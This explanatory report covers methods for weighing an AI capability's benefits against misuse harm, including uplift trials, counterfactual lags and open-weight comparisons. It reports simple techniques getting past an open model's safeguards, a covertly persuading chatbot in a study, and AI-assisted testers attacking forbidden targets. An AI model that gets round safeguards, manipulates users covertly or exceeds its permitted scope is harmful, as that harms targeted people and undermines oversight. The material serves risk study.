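# Methods for estimating whether an AI capability's benefits exceed its misuse harms

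## What has to be estimated, and compared with what

An AI capability is dual-use when it helps both people who build or protect things and people who attack them. Examples include finding flaws in software and explaining laboratory methods in biology. A developer with such a model has to decide whether to release it, to whom and under what restrictions, and governments sometimes take part in that decision. Researchers estimate whether the benefits of a release exceed the harm from misuse with methods such as trials with human participants, statistics on past attacks and mathematical models of attack and defense. Each method measures a different part of the answer, so none is sufficient alone.

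In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organizations that build or maintain important software, and also ran it on open-source code itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw the model found in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to every visitor. The model also produced a working demonstration of the attack. Such a demonstration shows wolfSSL's maintainers that a report deserves their time, and the flaw now has a fix. A thief who got the same output before the fix could have used it to collect bank passwords. No one could tell from the output alone which way it would be used, because that depended on who had it and whether the devices running wolfSSL had installed the fix.

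### Two worlds, four terms

The net benefit of a release is the good it adds minus the harm it adds, each measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the release. Every estimate of net benefit therefore has to describe what happens both with and without the release, although only one of these will occur.

Estimates of what would have happened without the release can easily be wrong. The wolfSSL flaw was in the code before any model analyzed it, and a human researcher, a criminal or another company's model might have found it later. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that developers use against misuse). If that forecast was right, withholding the model would have delayed access to this class of model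 by some months, and a fair comparison would include only the benefits and harms of those months, not all future ones.

There is disagreement about how much of other people's behavior belongs in the counterfactual. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discuss AI researchers who defend a risky publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that argument out and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This makes sense as a rule for setting norms, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the next one. But it doesn't measure net benefit, which depends on what one release changes given what others will actually do.

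Written out, with every term a difference between the two worlds:

Net benefit = B + D − M − L

B is the added benefit, D is the harm that defenders prevent because they have the model, M is the harm that attackers add because they have it, and L is the losses that nobody can undo. The expression simplifies the welfare model in Commey (2026), *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. L is counted once, but B, D and M build up year after year, so an estimate has to state the period it covers.

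B covers whatever people gain from the model apart from protection against attack, such as faster research, cheaper software or the privacy of running a model on their own machines. It counts gains to everyone, and Commey points out that these can differ from the developer's revenue in either direction. Restricted access protects subscription income whether or not it stops any attacks, while an open release can win a company its market even though the harm from misuse falls on other people.

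D depends on defenders acting on what they learn. On the day the model found the wolfSSL flaw, D was zero, and it grew only as devices received the fix. D also depends on whether a defense exists. As Shevlane and Dafoe note, programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically. For some viruses, however, every attempt to develop a vaccine has failed, so knowledge about a pathogen may not help defenders much. Two capabilities that are equally useful to attackers can therefore have very different net benefits.

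Estimating M starts with uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift alone does not cause harm, because someone who does better at one step still has to want to attack, obtain what the attack requires and complete all the other steps, many of which no model helps with. M is therefore the change in expected harm, where expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, added up over outcomes. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, also defines risk by combining the probability of a harm with its magnitude. It covers only marginal risk, the misuse risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues,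 2024) developed the idea of marginal risk into a framework.

L is the expected loss from being unable to withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed. Commey includes only losses of this kind in L and leaves ordinary misuse in M, so that the same harm isn't counted twice. Restricted models can also lead to such losses, for example if an intruder breaks into the provider's systems.

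D and M both affect the number and cost of attacks, so it is hard to infer net benefit from crime statistics. If attacks hold steady after a release, the model may have made no difference, or it may have helped both attackers and defenders a great deal, with the two effects cancelling out. Net benefit can also be positive when D − M, the net security effect, is negative, if B is large enough. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about their own framework, which leaves out benefits unrelated to security, and they therefore offer it as one input to a decision.

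### The options a developer compares

A developer can usually choose among several levels of access. The most restrictive is to let only its own staff use the model. It can also admit vetted users, who apply and pass a check, or open a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before its wider release. The more open options are to offer general access with safeguards or to publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.

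Anthropic's models went through several of these arrangements in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders and said it hoped to release it more widely once safeguards were strong enough. In June, it released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to all customers, but separate AI systems detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept the two forms in version 5.2. Organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs, and everyone else can use Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

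All of these are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, so the developer can monitor use and cut it off. Anthropic suspended access to both models after the June launch and later restored it. Nobody can suspend access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the benefits and risks of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider will alter or retire. They can also remove its safeguards and pass on copies that no one can recall.

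The same capability can therefore have a different net benefit under each option. In a defender-first window, M and B are both small because few people, including attackers, have the model. General access raises B a great deal, and raises M by whatever misuse gets past the safeguards. Safeguards can also block harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged of Fable 5's filters, and some of those requests presumably come from defenders. Open weights reach people whom no vetting program would cover, but bring the largest L. Timing also matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, argues that a head start helps defenders, but that getting the same improvement at the same time as attackers does not.

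Who can use a model also depends on more than whether it is available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) discusses this distinction in detail. A simple chat window lets people with few technical skills use a model, including malicious people. A very large open-weight model may be free to download but need more hardware than a would-be user has. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were released in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it, as Commey notes, which rules out small hospitals and most petty criminals.

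When there are several options, a positive net benefit is not enough to justify choosing one of them. Suppose that, compared with withholding a model, general access with safeguards is worth 5 units and publishing the weights is worth 3. Both options have benefits that exceed their harms, but publishing the weights would be worth 2 units less than the better choice. Analysts should state which alternative they used as the baseline. Much of the disagreement about open models arises because one side compares them with having no model at all, while the other compares them with the same model offered through a company's service.

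### Whose access changes

The terms of the equation add up effects on very different people, and Commey sorts them into three groups.

Skilled attackers with other routes to a capability include state agencies and well-funded criminal organizations. If a company withholds its model, they may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a comparable foreign model. A substitute is another model or tool that gives an actor roughly the same capability. The sooner these attackers would have a substitute, the less a release adds to what they can do. They have the skill to remove safeguards from open weights, so those safeguards hardly affect them.

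Low-skilled attackers lack those routes, so a release can give them nearly the whole capability at once. Safeguards matter most for this group, and even removable ones may deter someone who doesn't know how to remove them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. People below that zone cannot use what they read. The skill needed to reach the zone depends on what is released. Ready-made tools require much less skill than a research paper, and a model that carries out a task, rather than explaining it, should require even less.

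Defenders are the most varied group. A large software company has its own security researchers and probably has access to strong models, while a volunteer who maintains a software library may have neither. The counterfactual matters for defenders as it does for attackers, so a release adds little to D if the defenders it reaches could have found the same flaws without it.

This sorting matters because withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than hospitals and volunteer maintainers do, a restriction meant for the attackers delays the defenders for longer. Commey makes clear that release is not necessarily better even then, because the low-skilled attackers whom a restriction does stop may be numerous enough to outweigh the defenders it delays. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn against judging a release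 by the most capable attackers alone rather than by the whole population of wrongdoers.

### Common benefits and rare disasters

Most of B consists of small, frequent gains, such as an hour saved on a program or a better answer to a technical question. Researchers can measure these by sampling a few hundred users. Some misuse, such as fraud and routine break-ins, also happens every day and leaves records. But M also includes events such as a deliberately caused epidemic or the failure of a power grid, which are too rare to appear in a sample but large enough that they can determine the sum.

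A hypothetical release adds $1 billion of benefit a year and a small yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the added chance is one in a thousand, the release breaks even. At one in ten thousand it is worth $900 million a year, and at one in a hundred it loses $9 billion a year. Past experience is too limited to distinguish these cases, because even thirty years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of nearly one in ten. Analysts therefore usually break the catastrophe into steps and judge how likely each one is, so the result depends on expert judgment in a way that the figure for time saved does not. Combining the two figures also requires putting hours and deaths on one scale, and measurement cannot determine what that scale should be.

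The methods accordingly divide the work between them.

| Method | What it estimates | Where it enters the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | How much better people perform a task with the model | The starting point for M, and for B and D when the participants are legitimate users |
| Counterfactual comparison | What each group could do without the release | The baseline for every term |
| Attack base rates and risk models | How often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and what the damage is | Turns uplift into M |
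| Measures of benefit | The value that legitimate users gain | B, and the flaws defenders find, which feed D |
| Defender adoption lags | How long a protective capability takes to protect anyone | The size and timing of D |
| Offense-defense models | Which side gains more when both have the capability | D relative to M |
| Welfare models | The total under each release option | All four terms together |

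No method exists specifically for estimating L. Welfare models assume a value for it, and their results depend heavily on that choice. A high enough value can make any open-weight release look bad. Setting L to zero ignores the main difference between a model that its developer can withdraw and one that it cannot.

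## Uplift trials: measuring how much a model helps

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model, have others work without it, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. Trials take more time and money than benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers alone. But trials measure what people achieve with a model, including people who ask it the wrong questions or believe its wrong answers.

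### How a trial works

Researchers first decide what kind of actor to study and recruit people to stand in for it. Students who have never worked in a laboratory might stand in for an untrained attacker. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to a group with the model and the internet or to a control group with only the internet. If participants could choose, the more skilled or motivated ones might mostly pick the same group. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly, so the model probably caused any large gap in the results.

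Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they assign a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. Graders then score the work without knowing which group produced it, and the researchers compare the groups' scores. They can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. For example, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% is an increase of five percentage points, or a doubling. When few people succeed in either group, the ratio can be large even though few additional people succeed.

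### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in biology, which the nonprofit Active Site ran near Boston in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

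They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself. Participants handed in samples under coded names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them.

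The preregistered main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the model group about three times in four. The success rates for single tasks, most of them from Active Site's own summary, tend to be slightly higher for the group with models.

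| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual P < 0.05 threshold, although cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap widened to 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). That is weak evidence, since it is one favorable result among several tasks and two ways of counting participants. People with models also got further through the procedures, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a group that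 leads at one step will tend to lead at the next.

Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of the effect. They estimated the uplift on a typical task of this kind at 1.42 times. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate hindrance, and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1. The researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the measure they had registered.

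### What a null result can exclude

Whether the trial shows that the models did not help depends on its statistical power, the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With about 77 people in each group and a control success rate of 6.6%, the trial would have reached 80% power only if the success rate with models were about 22% under the usual two-sided test, or about 20% under the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for improvement. The trial would probably have missed a true doubling, to roughly 13%. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

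The trial was too small because so few people in the control group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and their sample was large enough to detect a gap that wide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would have needed about 250 people in each group, with each person spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

Four successes among 77 people are still hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%, and many specialists had expected a higher rate. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists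 were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The trial's margin of error includes the median forecast's ratio of a little over two, but not its 27% success rate with models. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make a large share of novices competent within eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether they doubled a small success rate.

Smaller trials can provide even weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to carry out a standard three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would give the model group a lead at least that large about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which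 makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The pilot did show some of the ways the help went wrong. For example, people using an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for rich description and abandon formal significance tests, because people and settings vary too much. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such tasks make a large effect obvious, but as the Boston trial shows, even a doubling of the success rate is very hard to detect when nearly everyone fails.

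### Why written tests show more uplift than laboratory work

The same generation of models helped novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to about 17% with models. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy somewhat more than tripled. The design was less strict than in Boston because ten participants alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned to one group.

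Novices with models scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison does not show what either group could do at its best.

Unlike a written test, which gives credit for each correct answer, an experiment fails if any one step fails. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognize unhealthy cells. Both groups in Boston rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

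Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Boston participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that much of the failure in the DNA assembly task came during planning, which a person can do entirely at a computer, before manual skill mattered. Many people had taken the Boston result as proof that tacit knowledge is the real barrier. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials, but many of those had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were following a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, not the 21% implied by the earlier count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the people who planned correctly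 may also have been the more careful workers.

Chat models can't easily give users practice, but developers can make later models give less wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing from their own laboratory experience that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse. This is informed opinion, and no trial has yet tested it with current models.

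*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory planning, also suggests that the planning problem persists. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Given ten attempts at each, it still left 14 of 50 unsolved. The failed plans usually read as complete and well reasoned, with errors that an experienced reader would notice but a novice would probably miss.

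In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 0.53 on a long virology problem and those without scored 0.58, which is no real difference. Everyone working on this problem had received the key scientific paper, so they did not need to search for information, a task where models often help. The models had not received the paper, and some refused to answer, so this was not a clean test. Still, the result suggests that uplift is not a fixed property of a model and depends heavily on what the control group has.

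### Trials in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity the whole task takes place on a computer, so tacit manual skill is no obstacle, and the uplift in the one substantial trial of 2026 was large. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 testers into 20 pairs of similar experience and randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member had no language model. Each tester spent eight hours on an identical copy of a test network, and experts awarded points for each confirmed weakness according to its severity.

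| Outcome | With model | Without model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Testers who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Testers who attacked forbidden targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both the higher score and more findings, a pattern chance would hardly ever produce. Forty people were enough here, though 153 had not been enough in Boston, because the effect was large and because a score measures degrees of success. A pass-or-fail result on a very hard task discards most of that information.

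The last row of the table covers harm caused by well-meaning users. Testers have permission to attack only certain machines. The group with the model made 505 attempts on targets outside those limits, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people made most of the 505 attempts, but the groups still differ in how many testers overstepped when those four are excluded.

Someone working without a model got the best individual score, 158. This is consistent with the strongest testers gaining less from a model, though one person's score is too little evidence to establish that. The control condition is also artificial, since 95% of respondents to a survey that Yu and colleagues ran alongside the trial had used language models for this work in the past year. The trial therefore measures the value of having a model compared with having none, not the marginal effect of releasing one more.

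Penetration testers do what attackers do, so the result is relevant both to the harm from attackers and to the work of defenders who look for weaknesses. Defenders must also repair what they find, and there is very little evidence on how much models help with that. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 60 freelance programmers will fix security flaws, some with a model's help and some without. After each repair, hidden tests will check whether the flaw is gone or the program merely appears to work. The researchers suspect that models will make repairs faster but less secure.

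So far there is only a pilot with eight doctoral students and a weak model, gpt-4o-mini. Repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 without it. Eight of the 16 repairs made with the model passed all the security tests, compared with seven of the 16 made without it. Two of the unaided repairs were false fixes that left the flaw in place, and none of the aided ones were. With so small a sample, these differences are far too small to mean anything, but they do not support the researchers' suspicion either.

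### The same ability in different settings

Persuasion trials do not need a proxy task, because researchers can ethically measure the outcome itself, such as a changed opinion or a donation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion trials also show that results can vary greatly with the setting, so this finding may not carry over to a chatbot that quietly slants its answers.

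Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). A chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

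The two conditions differed in more than secrecy, because the open conversations were about the policy throughout, while the covert arguments depended on users bringing it up. But someone using a chatbot for hidden influence would also have to wait for users to raise the subject, so an estimate of this kind of misuse based on the open conversations would have been about twenty times too high. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make, since the covert result is weak evidence about a campaign that argues openly with millions of people.

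The laboratory trials depend on their settings in the same way. In Boston, participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to acquire materials in secret, so their work was easier than an attacker's would be. The virus they produced was also simpler to make than influenza. However, they had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help. Nobody knows whether these differences cancel out or, if they don't, in which direction they bias the results.

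### Whether novices are the right people to test

Most biology trials recruit novices, which some biosecurity researchers consider a mistake. A novice may need help with so many steps that no model can supply it all, while a trained biologist may need help with only one or two. Trained biologists also know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer. If models can help biologists cause harm before they can help novices do so, trials with novices will reveal the risk too late.

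It still makes sense to test novices because they are by far the largest group, so even a small success rate among them could matter. Experts may also gain little, since they can already do most of the work. The Boston trial also settled a long-running disagreement about how many untrained people can do this work without AI, a figure that any later estimate will need.

The evidence on experts comes from written plans. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts who used Claude 3 in 2024. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview two years later, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though the graders considered no plan fully workable.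 This suggests that expert uplift has grown, but models help most with tasks like writing plans. Published trials of hands-on laboratory work have so far used only novices.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wants pilot studies with experts to begin now, though it expects them to be much harder to run than trials with novices. One of its researchers, Luca Righetti, was a senior author of the Boston trial. Experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is new research, and the work may be sensitive. A reasonable compromise would be to test people with some training, such as biology graduates, on the same tasks that the Boston novices attempted.

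### When the models and their users change

AI companies released four new leading models while the Boston trial was under way. In its essay on the trial's lessons, METR treats the slowness of trials relative to model releases as the central difficulty. A rigorous trial takes many weeks, but a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. But it took four people more than a year, and METR considers staff who can run such an operation the scarcest resource.

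METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. Each trial would show how far the benchmark scores can be trusted. Since most of the cost is fixed, one trial could include several models. METR limits the proposal to releases that a company can still correct. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, provided the risk during the wait was tolerable. For an open-weight model, a result that arrives after release is too late. METR also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because building and testing them takes months.

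The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed do not expect results to change quickly. After learning the outcome in Boston, they gave a median forecast of 7% success with models if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their earlier forecasts had been too high, and they may have overcorrected. Later models have partly stopped giving the wrong advice that held novices back in 2025.

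A trial's result depends on how well people use the model as well as how good the model is. In Boston, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping. METR accepts that trials may underestimate what people will achieve once they have better habits and better software around the model. Training participants for longer would reduce this underestimate, but they would then no longer resemble people who simply open a chatbot. The heaviest users in Boston did no better at cell culture than the lightest, so using a model more is evidently not enough to improve results.

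Safeguards also vary between trials. The Boston participants used models without safety classifiers, the separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards, and 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Yu and colleagues chose a model partly because it seldom refused security work. Trials without safeguards are a better guide to the effects of releasing open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Trials meant to inform general access through a company's service should include the safeguards that service will have. Testing a model with and without safeguards in the same trial would estimate how much they reduce uplift and how much they hinder legitimate users.

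A deeper difficulty is that an AI agent, which plans and carries out a task by itself, may leave little for a human to do. The agent in Yu and colleagues' trial scored 76, well above the average for people without a model and slightly above the average for people with one. Measuring only how much a model improves a person's performance would miss most of what such an agent can do. But the agent never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people working with the same model did, so people were still contributing something, at least with that model.

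In biology, agents are further from working alone. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could choose and operate specialist research software, which normally takes an expert. Many of the seven models chose suitable software for about 80% of simple requests, but they did worse when the request was part of a realistic project, and most could not operate the software consistently. Closed models also often refused. Someone still has to do the physical work. The practical response is to add to each trial a third group in which the agent works alone, as Yu and colleagues did. When the agent alone performs as well as people who have the model, user skill no longer limits misuse, and testing the agent alone becomes the more informative measure.

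### Testing attackers and defenders together

Researchers have almost never measured uplift to attackers and to defenders in the same trial. Estimates for the two groups come from different tasks, models and participants, so the difference between them means little. Yu and colleagues measured how well people find weaknesses, and Biolo and colleagues plan to measure how well people repair them. A combined trial could build on both designs.

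Pairs of teams would work on identical copies of a network with flaws that neither team knows about. One team would try to break in and the other to find and fix the flaws first, while hidden tests check that the network still does its job. The researchers would decide at random which teams have the model, giving four combinations. The outcome would be the share of systems that the attackers break into. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

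| | Defenders without the model | Defenders with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without the model | 20% | 10% |
| Attackers with the model | 50% | 25% |

The model raises the break-in rate by 30 percentage points when only attackers have it and lowers it by 10 when only defenders do, so adding the two effects would predict a rise from 20% to 40% when both sides have it. In this example the rate rises to only 25%, because defenders with the model fix many of the flaws that attackers with the model would have used. Only a trial that includes the fourth combination, in which both sides have the model, can show this. Giving defenders the model some days before attackers would also imitate a defender-first window and show how much a head start helps.

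Even this trial would make defenders look more effective than they are, because a fix takes effect at once on a test network but reaches real users slowly. The problem is worse in biology, because a trial can measure within weeks whether someone completes a laboratory procedure, but developing a vaccine takes months or years, where one is possible at all. Researchers could compare smaller tasks, such as designing a diagnostic test, but they would need separate evidence of how much such a test protects people.

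## Counterfactual comparison: what people could get without the release

The control group in the Boston trial had no AI, but that is no longer anyone's real alternative, because people can download another model if one refuses their request. To estimate what a particular release adds, analysts need to know what each kind of user could have obtained without it, and how soon.

### The marginal-risk framework

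*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for analyzing the misuse of an open-weight model. Applied to criminals who break into hospital networks and demand a ransom, they look like this:

1. **Threat.** Analysts state who would misuse the model, for what purpose and against whom.
2. **Existing risk.** Criminals already extort hospitals, so analysts record how often this happens, and at what cost, without the model.
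3. **Existing defenses.** Backups, software updates and police work already stop some attacks or limit the damage.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Analysts look for evidence that the model adds to the harm that closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Hospitals might counter the extra attacks cheaply, perhaps by using the same model to find their own weak points, or they might need years to replace old equipment.
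6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** Analysts state what they have assumed, for example that the criminals can afford the hardware, so that others can check whether the conclusion depends on it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues used the framework to review studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons. Most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They also covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate had been so heated. For example, a researcher who shows that a model can write a convincing scam email has completed the first step, while a critic who replies that spam filters will catch it is addressing the third, so both can be right.

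In February 2024, the review found low marginal risk in some cases where earlier technology provided evidence, including the automated search for software flaws. It warned that the risk would change as models and defenses changed. By autumn 2026, an open-weight model could turn flaws into complete, working attacks without human help. Researchers now have much better evidence for the fourth step, at least about what the models themselves can do, but they still know little about how much more a person achieves with a new open model than with the previous one. A trial could measure this difference by giving its control group last year's best open-weight model.

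### Measuring the lag

To find out when substitutes become available, researchers give open-weight and closed models the same tasks. They then count the months between the release dates of a closed model and an open-weight model that matches its score.

In July 2026 AISI put this lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from a simulated company network, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because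 it has few such simulations.

The range describes the leading open model better than it describes open models in general. On the simulated network, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber tasks even when new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier on that test by more than seven months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity. Across all subjects, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI uses item response theory to combine its benchmarks. This statistical method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took partly different tests can be compared on one scale.

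Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. In September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). These Anthropic researchers compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. They found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close, which implies a lag of four to five months. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from the contrast in safeguards,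 but not from reporting that a free model has nearly caught up with its own.

The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for the same model. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Most recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model released in October by the Chinese company Moonshot performed about as well as a closed model from June.

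| Tester | Open model | Tasks | Closed match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building attacks | Claude Mythos Preview (near match) | 4–5 months |
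| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months |

### Why the figures differ

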